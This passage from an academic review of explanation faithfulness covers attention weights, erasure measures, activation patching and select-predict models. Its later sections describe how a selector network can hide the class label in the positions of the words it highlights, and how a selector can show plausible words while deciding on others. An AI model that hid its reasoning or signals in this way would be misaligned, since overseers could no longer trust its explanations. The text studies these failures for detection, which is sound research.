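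Suppose annotators highlighted "disappointed" in the review of the film about Iran. The original toy classifier relies on "Iran", but an explanation that marks "Iran" scores 0, while one that marks "disappointed" scores 1. Nobody looked at the explanations, but the annotators' beliefs about good reasons still determined the scores.

The rules still allow people to take part in some tests. In the experiment by González and colleagues, crowd workers had to predict a model's answer, and a prediction was right if it matched the model's actual answer. The workers' beliefs could distort the result, but their approval did not count as success.

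### Four objections

A competent model may well use the reasons that people would use. If a classifier labels nearly every film review correctly, it probably gives some weight to words of praise and complaint, and a highlight on such words is more likely to be faithful than one on commas. Plausibility can therefore be evidence of faithfulness, as in the first row of the table, where approval raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.36. But nobody can know that the approval rates are 80% and 60% without having tested a number of explanations for faithfulness by some other means. The evidence is also weakest for the models that most need an explanation, because a model that has learned an odd rule does not use the reasons that people would use.

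Experts may already know how a model works. A reader who has seen the toy classifier's weights can say with certainty that the highlight on "disappointed" hides the word that decided the output, so Jacovi and Goldberg go too far when they write that humans cannot judge faithfulness. Their dilemma also leaves out people who understand a model but still want to check an explanation written for others. These objections do not affect the four premises, because the second premise is about raters who see only the input, the output and the explanation. An expert who has inspected the weights has other evidence, and should report that instead of an opinion of the highlight.

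*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient may find an explanation full of technical terms convincing while a doctor recognises that its reasoning is flawed. The doctor is therefore the better judge of whether the explanation makes medical sense. But medical knowledge does not enable the doctor to tell how the model produced its output, so a medically sound explanation can still be unfaithful.

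People can often recognise a solution that they could not have found, if they have a way to check it. Few people could say which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that the answer is 89 times 97. A reader looking at a heatmap has no comparable check that would expose an unfaithful explanation. If the reader can also delete the coloured words and run the model again, they may be able to recognise a faithful explanation, but then the rerun establishes the claim rather than the reader's impression of the heatmap.

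The last objection is that plausibility helps researchers decide what to test, and it does. A network has far too many components to test every causal claim about it, and a hunch that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a sensible place to start. But researchers who rely on hunches will be slow to test mechanisms that no person would have thought of, such as the waves that a small network used for modular addition. They may also stop looking too early. *Sensible AI* (2022), which applies research on how people make sense of events to explanations of models, argues that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one. Its example is a radiologist who might not examine a saliency map carefully even though the model relies on a misleading correlation.

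### Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility, which does not establish faithfulness, is not a worthwhile goal in its own right either. They draw on Miller's survey of research on human explanations, which describes several purposes an explanation can serve, including learning, teaching, assigning blame and persuading. The person giving an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg liken an incorrect prediction accompanied by a persuasive explanation to an intentional lie, and one accompanied by an honest explanation to an innocent mistake. They conclude that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue".

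"Lying" is a figure of speech here, since a program that draws highlights need not intend anything. The people who reward it for convincing readers bear the ethical responsibility. Jacovi and Goldberg offer a reasonable alternative, which is to help users follow the steps that led to the decision and let them judge whether those steps make sense.

Jin and colleagues agree that plausibility is the wrong target, and examine the benefits its supporters expect, such as explanations that are easier to understand. In their example, a classifier tells bees from flies partly by the flowers in the picture. A heatmap that colours a flower puzzles most people. They can understand it once they read in a caption that the model used the flower, although a flower is still a poor reason for calling an insect a bee. So designers can make an explanation clearer by adding information, without changing the reason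 it gives.

Another expected benefit is trust. In the study with neurosurgeons, the heatmaps' plausibility scores averaged 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. Agreement is an imperfect sign of trust, because a surgeon might have reached the same decision alone. But Jin and colleagues still found an effect of plausibility after adjusting for how easy each scan was. They argue that this kind of trust will not last, because users who notice convincing explanations for wrong answers may stop trusting the system altogether.

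They also compared 16 heatmap methods and found that those with higher average plausibility produced a larger share of misleading explanations, which they define as convincing explanations of predictions that are probably wrong. This is not very surprising, since high plausibility is part of the definition. They acknowledge that the methods also differed in faithfulness, so the pattern may not hold among highly faithful ones. The finding is still a reason not to choose a method by how good its heatmaps look, because the model makes the same mistakes whichever method explains them.

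Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to use the features people consider important can improve its predictions. But they compare an explanation method to a telescope, which is independent of whatever made the objects it shows. If the model now relies on better features, the improvement is in the model rather than in the explanation method. For explanation methods, they recommend aiming for a high correlation between how plausible an explanation is and whether the prediction is correct, which would help users know when to reject a prediction. In their earlier work on grading brain tumours, this correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the 16 methods. A high correlation would not make explanations faithful, so they treat faithfulness as a separate minimum requirement.

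Many researchers still want explanations to be plausible. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explaining a model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as desirable because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives the most detailed reason, which is that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful and plausible to be intelligible. The classifier that looks at flowers and the highlight on "Iran" are both counterexamples to the last step. An engineer can understand and use the highlight because it reveals a bad reason. If plausibility were necessary for every purpose, no explanation could expose a fault that users find hard to believe.

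*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recognises that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true. It reports that users never expressed a wish to understand a model's mechanics, and suggests that they may benefit more from an account that fits their situation than from exhaustive technical detail. A bank customer who asks how to get a loan next time may not care about the layers of a network. But if the explanation recommends paying off a credit card and the model ignores credit cards, following that advice will not change the model's decision.

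Herrewijnen and colleagues defend language models' self-explanations because such explanations can help people act. They call them "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", but concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also propose treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. For example, a medical system might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

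These two positions are hard to reconcile if the text is treated as an explanation of the model. If it is only an argument about the patient, the doctor can check it against the scan and the blood tests, and it does not matter whether the model reached its conclusion the same way. The system should then label the text as evidence about the patient, because a heading such as "Why the model chose this diagnosis" would again make it a causal claim about the model, which the doctor cannot check.

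## How faithfulness is defined and tested

A doctor cannot check whether a text headed "Why the model chose this diagnosis" is correct. A researcher with access to the model can try, but first has to decide what would count as a correct account of the model's reasoning. There was no standard definition, so the papers that Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed in 2020 tended to introduce their own tests for whatever properties their writers thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests. They were describing the field's working definitions, not recommending them. They left the validity of the assumptions to later work and called them nearly impossible to satisfy in full.

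### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations of two models that always agree. An explanation would also be unfaithful if it led to different decisions from the model's own, which is easy to test. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can measure how often its predictions match the original's. A tree that matches 940 of 1,000 predictions has a fidelity of 94%. A heatmap makes no predictions, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed showing people the input and the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output.

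Half of the assumption is safe, since two models that compute in the same way will give the same outputs. The other half fails even for very small programs. An engineer could swap the toy classifier's sum (+1 for "interesting", −2 for "Iran", −0.5 for "disappointed") for three rules, which a program tries in order until one applies:

1. If the review contains "Iran", it is negative.
2. If it contains "interesting", it is positive.
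3. If it contains "disappointed", it is negative.

These rules give the same verdict as the sums for every possible review. But on the review of the film about Iran, the program stops at the first rule and never looks for "disappointed", while the sum subtracts half a point for that word. A faithful method would report this difference, and under the model assumption it would count as unfaithful for doing so.

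The prediction assumption holds that a single model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two nearly identical cases in very different ways. Kindermans and colleagues proposed a test that adds a constant to the input and checks whether the explanation changes while the output stays the same. Such tests are hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. One pair of inputs can show that a method is unfaithful, but showing that it is faithful would take a huge number of pairs.

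The three rules are also a counterexample here. They reject "Disappointed by this film about Iran" because of "Iran". If the reviewer writes "Iraq" instead, the rules still reject the review, but because of "disappointed". A faithful explanation therefore has to change completely, even though the inputs differ by only one letter and the verdict is the same.

Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. If this holds, a heatmap can be faithful, at least under certain circumstances. Researchers usually test this by erasure. They remove the words that the heatmap marks as important and see whether the output changes, or remove the others and see whether it stays the same. Sun gives an example of what the linearity assumption leaves out. A fact-checking model compares a claim with a passage of evidence, and the name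 "Rodney" supports the verdict because it occurs in both. A heatmap with one score per word can colour both occurrences, but it cannot show that the verdict depends on the match between them.

### The dispute over attention

Two of these assumptions collided in the 2019 dispute over attention weights. Most of the models in that dispute read a text with a recurrent network, which goes through the words in both directions and produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ for each position *t*. An attention component then computes a weight αₜ for each position, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum

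h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ.

A heatmap of attention weights seems to show which words the prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if it does, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They compared the attention weights with two other scores. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word, and the other was the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for the gradient and 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was close to 0.1. The gradient and deletion scores generally agreed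 much better with each other than either did with attention.

For the other check, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They then searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had put a large weight on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap of the original weights would be misleading, since "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

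This argument relies on the prediction assumption, under which a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for the same input and almost the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and adjusted them for one text at a time. With 179 words in an average IMDb review and only one number to predict, many sets of weights would be expected to lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also maintained that attention offers one explanation rather than the only one, so finding another does not refute it.

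They ran four experiments of their own. In the simplest, they forced the model to give every word the same attention weight. On two sets of news texts, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) barely fell, going from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. They argued that the model did not need attention for these tasks, so showing that its weights were arbitrary proved little about whether attention can serve as an explanation.

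They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. When the model predicted diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the weights for patients without the disease already varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for this task less impressive.

The experiment closest to a fair retest of Jain and Wallace's result trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions on all texts while using attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, the second model's F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed considerably from the original's, though less than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

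Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, although on one of the four tasks, classifying types of anaemia, the imitator's weights were just as useful. This result counters the claim that attention is arbitrary, but it does not show that the original model's prediction depended on the words with the largest weights, because the scores come from a different network.

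Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the second model is a counterexample to the faithfulness of attention only under the model assumption. If two models can agree for different reasons, as the sums and the three rules do, then the second model may work differently from the original, and each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. So the experiment Wiegreffe and Pinter designed to be fairer than Jain and Wallace's also depends on an assumption that is false in general.

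The dispute is also the background to Jacovi and Goldberg's warning not to take "inherently interpretable" models on trust. Rudin had argued that people should use models designed to be understood, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Attention looked like such a design because anyone can read off the weights, and they are factors in the computation. But the weight at a position multiplies *h*ₜ, which already contains information from the other words, so a large weight on "waste" does not mean that the model relied on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was why attention weights agreed poorly with gradients. They had some evidence for this, since agreement on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that does not mix the words. How far attention weights can be trusted may therefore depend on the network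 that produces *h*ₜ, which the heatmap does not show.

### What deleting words can measure

Jacovi and Goldberg credit Yu and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues, both in 2019, with turning erasure into two measures. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to its original output, then

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlight),

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlight alone).

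A logistic function can convert the toy classifier's totals into probabilities. The probability of a negative verdict is 1/(1 + eᵗ), where *t* is the total. The full review of the film about Iran has a total of −1.5, so its probability of a negative verdict is 0.82.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
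| Iran | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the classifier's confidence drops substantially when the highlighted words are deleted. Deleting "disappointed" lowers the classifier's confidence by only 9 percentage points, while deleting "Iran" lowers it by 44.

For sufficiency, by contrast, a lower value is better. "Disappointed" alone gives a 0.62 probability of a negative verdict, 20 points below the original. "Iran" alone gives 0.88, more than the whole review, because the highlight leaves out "interesting", which had lowered the probability. Its sufficiency is therefore negative. "Disappointed" alone still produces a negative verdict, so a test that looked only at the label would have passed it despite the 20-point drop.

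Even this classifier does not quite satisfy the linearity assumption for probabilities. The effects of deleting words add up exactly in its total score, but the logistic function that converts this score to a probability is nonlinear. Deleting "disappointed" lowers the probability by 0.09 and deleting "Iran" lowers it by 0.44, a sum of 0.53, but deleting both lowers it by 0.55.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose another classifier gives a negative verdict with a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "dull" or "boring", and 0.05 if it contains neither. For the review "A dull, boring film", a highlight on "dull" has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the word alone produces the full 0.95. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a complete failure on that test, because "boring" keeps the probability at 0.95 when "dull" is removed. Both results are correct,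 because the classifier needs only one of the two words.

A highlight on every word always has a sufficiency of 0 because it leaves nothing out, but the reader learns nothing from it. For a fair comparison, researchers have to use highlights of similar length. They also need to know how each method computes its scores. Sun describes methods that produce a heatmap by deleting or masking words one at a time and recording the change in output. These methods have an advantage in an erasure test because the test repeats much of the same procedure.

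Deletion has another drawback, though it doesn't affect the toy classifier, which only looks for three words. Without "Iran", the review reads "Interesting movie about the history of, only disappointed that it's so short." A network trained on complete sentences may never have seen anything like this, and a one-word review is even more unusual. If the network's confidence drops, the cause may be partly the missing word and partly the broken sentence. A researcher could keep the sentence natural by replacing "Iran" with "Peru". But the experiment would then measure the difference between "Iran" and "Peru", so a model that reacts the same way to every country would appear to ignore countries altogether.

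*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) classes both measures as tests of "explanatory" faithfulness and reserves "causal" faithfulness for cases where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the answer depends on that text. The names are unfortunate, because an erasure test also checks a causal claim, though only about the input and not about the steps between input and answer.

### Ablation and activation patching

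To test a claim about those steps, researchers have to change the activations. The simplest way is ablation:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the outputs.
2. Run it again on the same inputs, but overwrite one component's activation, for example with zeros or with its average over many inputs.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and compare the outputs.

If the outputs change, the researcher may say that overwriting this component in this way affected the model on these inputs. If the outputs don't change, the model may still use the component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a small model. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

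| What the researcher does | Y when X is 0 | Y when X is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Sets A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row shows that the two components together account for all of the behaviour, although the second and third rows on their own suggest that neither matters. This is the same pattern as with "dull" and "boring", but inside the model. According to *The Dead Salmons*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when researchers ablate a component of a language model, other pathways compensate, and they called this the hydra effect.

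Backup pathways also make it hard to settle on one explanation. A diagram that contains only A reproduces the model's outputs perfectly, and so does a diagram that contains only B. Preferring the smallest diagram does not help, because both are equally small and A and B play the same role in the model. Different interventions can rule out both diagrams. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output changes to 1, which the diagram with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the diagram with only A, leaving only a diagram with both components. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the rival explanations.

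Setting A to the value it would have had for another input is what activation patching does. In the example of the two capitals, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "the capital of Italy is" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "the capital of France is" and record the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the prompt about France again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one from the prompt about Italy.
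4. Let the later layers compute as usual and see how far the probabilities have moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

If they have moved a long way, the researcher may say that changing this activation is enough to shift the answer on this prompt.

The result depends on which runs are compared and which one is copied into the other. In the small model, copying A from the run with X = 1 into the run with X = 0 changes the output, so A seems to control it. Copying A from the run with X = 0 into the run with X = 1 changes nothing, because B is still 1, so A seems irrelevant. Both experiments are sound, but running only one would probably lead to the wrong conclusion. The result also depends on the second prompt. Patching from "the currency of France is" would find the activations that separate capitals from currencies, which may not be the ones that separate France from Italy. *The Dead Salmons*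 cites Zhang and Nanda (2024) for the finding that patching results are sensitive to experimental design.

Patching can also send an effect along a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose the small model had a third component, C, which is 0 for every input but would also make the output 1 if it were ever 1. Forcing C to 1 would change the output, even though C never affects the output on real inputs. Copying the whole of C from a real run is harmless, because C is 0 in every real run. But overwriting only part of an activation can produce a combination of values that no input would. *The Dead Salmons* cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who showed that such partial patching can activate alternative pathways and create the illusion of an explanation.

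Interventions are still useful, because the measured effect of a particular change is a fact about the model. *The Dead Salmons* objects to inferring "this component is where the mechanism is" from "changing this component has a large effect". Backup pathways make that inference unsafe. Readers may be tempted to draw the same inference from the arrows in an attribution graph.

### Explanations of random networks

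The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity correlated with the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

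Explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a meaningful mechanism in it has found something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons* lists published examples for many kinds of method, from saliency maps that still look plausible after the weights are randomised to causal analyses of internal components. It also includes a demonstration with a randomly weighted version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The performance of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, is harder to dismiss. It predicted the reviewer's opinion from the random network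 better than chance.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and ask whether the trained one stands out. With *B* copies, the researcher computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small *p* means that a random network would rarely do as well. With B copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

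The researchers ran this test with 100 random copies of BERT. Probes for the reviewer's opinion did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the researchers could not distinguish them statistically from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, stood out from those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on a small language model called Pythia estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. By the final layers, probes on the trained network did clearly better than those on the random ones.

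The probes work even though the random layers have learned nothing about film reviews, because the lists of numbers that represent individual words already contain much of the information and some of it survives those layers. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the trained layers compute. For other questions, a researcher can create a baseline by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a copy of the model from early in its training.

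*The Dead Salmons* rightly calls this test a low bar. A diagram showing only A and another showing only B would both pass easily, and they can't both be complete. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers state which questions the explanation should answer, report how uncertain it is, and list all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

### Testing the tests

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) observed that measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanations, and proposed grading the measures by their diagnosticity. A measure's diagnosticity is the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations, when one is already known to be more faithful than the other. A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and random guessing has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

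It is hard to find pairs of explanations in which one is known to be faithful and the other unfaithful. For heatmaps, a researcher can use random scores as the unfaithful explanation, but random words would not make an explanation in text. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) solves this by editing the facts stored in a model. One of its four tasks uses questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and two versions of the model, one edited to store Berlin as the capital and the other London. Both should answer "No", but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first version. In another task, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2 both before and after an edit that reclassifies the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.

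The whole design depends on models that agree for different reasons, which the model assumption rules out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures of the faithfulness of text explanations on two language models, with about 7 and 9 billion parameters. Some measures check whether the explanation helps to predict the model's answer, and others check whether damaging the model's written reasoning changes the answer. All seven often did no better than chance. Measures that gave a continuous score did better than those that only returned "faithful" or "unfaithful".

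This result is discouraging, but the experiment has weaknesses. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by supplying the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to fit the edits. If a model ignored the planted fact and answered "No" for some other reason, the explanation labelled as faithful would be wrong, and a good measure would be marked down for correctly rating it unfaithful. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava separately analysed how reliable the edits were. Their findings also concern explanations in text, so they do not show that comprehensiveness or sufficiency fail as often for highlights. Sun, whose thesis includes a framework for testing measures of faithfulness for written reasoning, concludes more cautiously that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

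### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg foresaw part of this problem in 2020. They saw a trend of researchers treating the assumptions as a pass-or-fail standard and declaring a method unfaithful after finding a counterexample. They considered this unproductive because any approximation must differ from the model on some inputs, so every method would fail. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for criteria for judging when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

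They suggested two ways to grade faithfulness. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is by region of input, down to a single case, so that a user could rely on an explanation of one decision even if the method fails elsewhere.

Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights were much better explanations in models that process each word separately. In their diabetes task, changing the weights did alter the prediction for patients with the disease, probably because a few words in the record strongly indicated the diagnosis. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models to reproduce another model's predictions with different attention weights, both for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.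 The technique had worked for classification but did not produce different weights in these tasks. That might mean attention is more faithful in them, or only that the technique was too weak to find the alternatives.

The nearest thing to a general definition of a grade comes from *The Dead Salmons*. It treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the model that has to answer questions about what the model would do, including what it would do after an intervention. The researcher declares the set of questions and how often each one should count, and the grade is the average error,

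L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that explanation e implies),

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. An explanation with a lower *L* is more faithful for those questions.

We can compute such a grade for the toy classifier by asking what its verdict is after we delete each combination of "interesting", "Iran" and "disappointed". Counting the original, this gives eight versions of the review, one of which has a total of zero and therefore no verdict. One explanation is that a review is negative if it contains "Iran" and positive otherwise. The rival explanation is that it is negative if it contains "disappointed" and positive otherwise. The table shows how many verdicts each explanation predicts correctly.

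| Versions of the review | "Iran" decides | "Disappointed" decides |
|---|---|---|
| The four with "Iran" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The three without "Iran" that have a verdict | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All seven | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Neither explanation is perfect, but the one about "Iran" is clearly better overall. It is completely reliable for reviews that mention the country, and as good as the other explanation for reviews that don't. A single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" would show none of this.

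Later work has done more to define grades of faithfulness than to assign them to explanations of real networks. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency produce a number for every input, but nobody has established what number is good enough for a court or a hospital. Diagnosticity grades the measures, not the explanations. In *The Dead Salmons*, the average error depends on which questions the researcher chooses, and researchers may choose questions that favour a preferred explanation if they state their choice openly. Oh and Jin's standard of "faithful enough" also varies with what people want to do with the explanation. Anyone who publishes a grade therefore needs to report the model, task, inputs and interventions behind it.

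## Faithful explanations that readers misunderstand

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and still mislead people who take it to mean something that nobody tested. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) calls the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete" and proposes a stricter property that includes faithfulness. Its main evidence comes from a type of model that researchers designed to produce faithful highlights.

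### Models that select words before they predict

A select-predict model consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words, and the predictor receives only the marked words and produces the output. For a text *x*, a selector *s* and a predictor *p*,

h = s(x),  output = p(h ⊙ x),

where *h* is the highlight's mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ blanks out the words marked 0. Lei and colleagues proposed this design in 2016 and trained the two networks together. Bastings and colleagues (2019) changed the training technique, and a third method, called FRESH, trains the selector first and the predictor afterwards.

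Researchers called these highlights faithful because the marked words were provably the predictor's only input. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a guarantee that no unselected word contributes to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg mention people who would value such a guarantee, including users who dispute a decision because the model ignored something, and developers who want to know whether a model looked at the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. But the guarantee covers only the predictor, not the selector, which reads every word.

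### Labels hidden in the highlight

A selector network could classify the text by itself and pass the answer to the predictor in code, and ordinary training does not prevent this. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such a model on purpose. An ordinary classifier labels the whole review as positive or negative. The selector then marks the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, and the predictor learns to tell one word from two. For the negative review of the film about Iran, this model would highlight "Interesting movie". A reader might conclude that the model had misunderstood the word "interesting", when the predictor had used only the number of marked words.

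Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a Trojan explanation when it carries information in a way its readers do not expect. A selector may encode the class in the positions of the words it marks, or in an arbitrary choice of what to mark, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. It can also signal one class by leaving out anything that would suggest the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models could use such codes by training a separate network to predict each model's decision from the mask without the words.

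| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 50% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.22% |
| AGNews (news stories, four classes) | 25% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.35% |

The mask predicted the decision better than chance in all six cases, although only slightly for FRESH on SST-2. On another dataset, Evidence Inference, the masks from Lei and colleagues' method did about as well as chance (33.45% against 33.33%). Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the predictor may be using the mask's pattern, but these results don't prove that it does. A mask can be informative even when the selector marks only relevant words. For example, if business stories tend to be longer than sports stories, the length of the mask is a clue to the topic.

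Their second experiment has a better baseline. They counted commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the highlighted text and tried to predict the model's decision from the counts. On AGNews, the predictions were correct 43% to 48% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 41% using the same counts from the full text. Selection had therefore made these clues only slightly more informative.

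The training objective can reward an explanation method for encoding the label in its choice of input parts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* for a selector and predictor that are trained together, with a penalty for each part selected. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one part. The selector classifies the input and encodes the class in the position of the part it selects, so the predictor needs only that position. Jethani and colleagues also trained a method called L2X to select a single pixel from images of handwritten digits, and it still identified the digit 96% of the time. One pixel's brightness gives very little information about the digit, but its position can identify the digit because ten positions are enough to encode ten classes.

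To expose the problem, Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator on randomly selected parts, so the choice of position conveys nothing about the digit. If the original predictor can identify the digit from the chosen pixel but the evaluator cannot, the pixel's position probably encoded the digit. Training a fresh predictor on the selected parts would not expose the problem, because that predictor could learn the same code.

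More recent experiments found similar problems in text. Liu and colleagues show a beer review, which they acknowledge picking by hand, for which the selector's entire explanation of a positive label was a full stop. They also stopped rewarding a selector for accuracy, so that it marked a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little real information about the beer. The first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns rather than learned a code that would work elsewhere.

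Their other test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select words from negative reviews that the predictor would classify as positive, and vice versa. The attacker succeeded very often against a standard select-predict model. When they also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate dropped to around 50%, about chance.

### A selector that has already decided

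A highlight can mislead even if it contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a selector that has learned to imitate human highlights. Given the review of the film about Iran, it reaches a negative verdict because of the word "Iran", but sends the predictor "disappointed", the word that people would have marked. The predictor then returns a negative verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

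The toy classifier can serve as an example. Suppose the selector adds up the usual weights (+1 for "interesting", −2 for "Iran", −0.5 for "disappointed") and passes on "disappointed" if the total is negative or "interesting" if it is positive. The predictor outputs "negative" for "disappointed" and "positive" for "interesting". For the original review the total is −1.5, so the highlight is "disappointed" and the verdict is negative. If the film were about Hawaii, the total would be +0.5, and the highlight and the verdict would both change, although "disappointed" would still be in the review. The verdict on the original review therefore depended on "Iran", which the selector never passed to the predictor.

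A predictor can learn to rely on a weak clue because the selector, by choosing when to show it, makes it a strong one. Suppose that 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and that 60 of them are negative, while the other 40 say things like "not disappointed". A predictor that was shown the word in all 100 could be right only 60% of the time. But the selector receives the full reviews and marks the word only when it classifies the review as negative. If it does so for 54 of the 60 negative reviews and 4 of the 40 positive ones, then 54 of the 58 reviews (93%) in which the predictor is shown the word are negative. Liu and colleagues describe the general mistake as confusing the probability of a label given certain words with its probability given that this selector chose them.

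Asking people to predict the model's output from the highlight may not reveal a dominant selector either, because a reader who sees "disappointed" and predicts a negative verdict will be right even if the selector is dominant.

People also find it hard to learn how a selector makes its choices. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with words of similar meaning. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the highlight changed in about 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. They then showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten of a model's decisions and asked them to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. The study was small, but its participants were better prepared than most users would be.

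### Social attribution and aligned faithfulness

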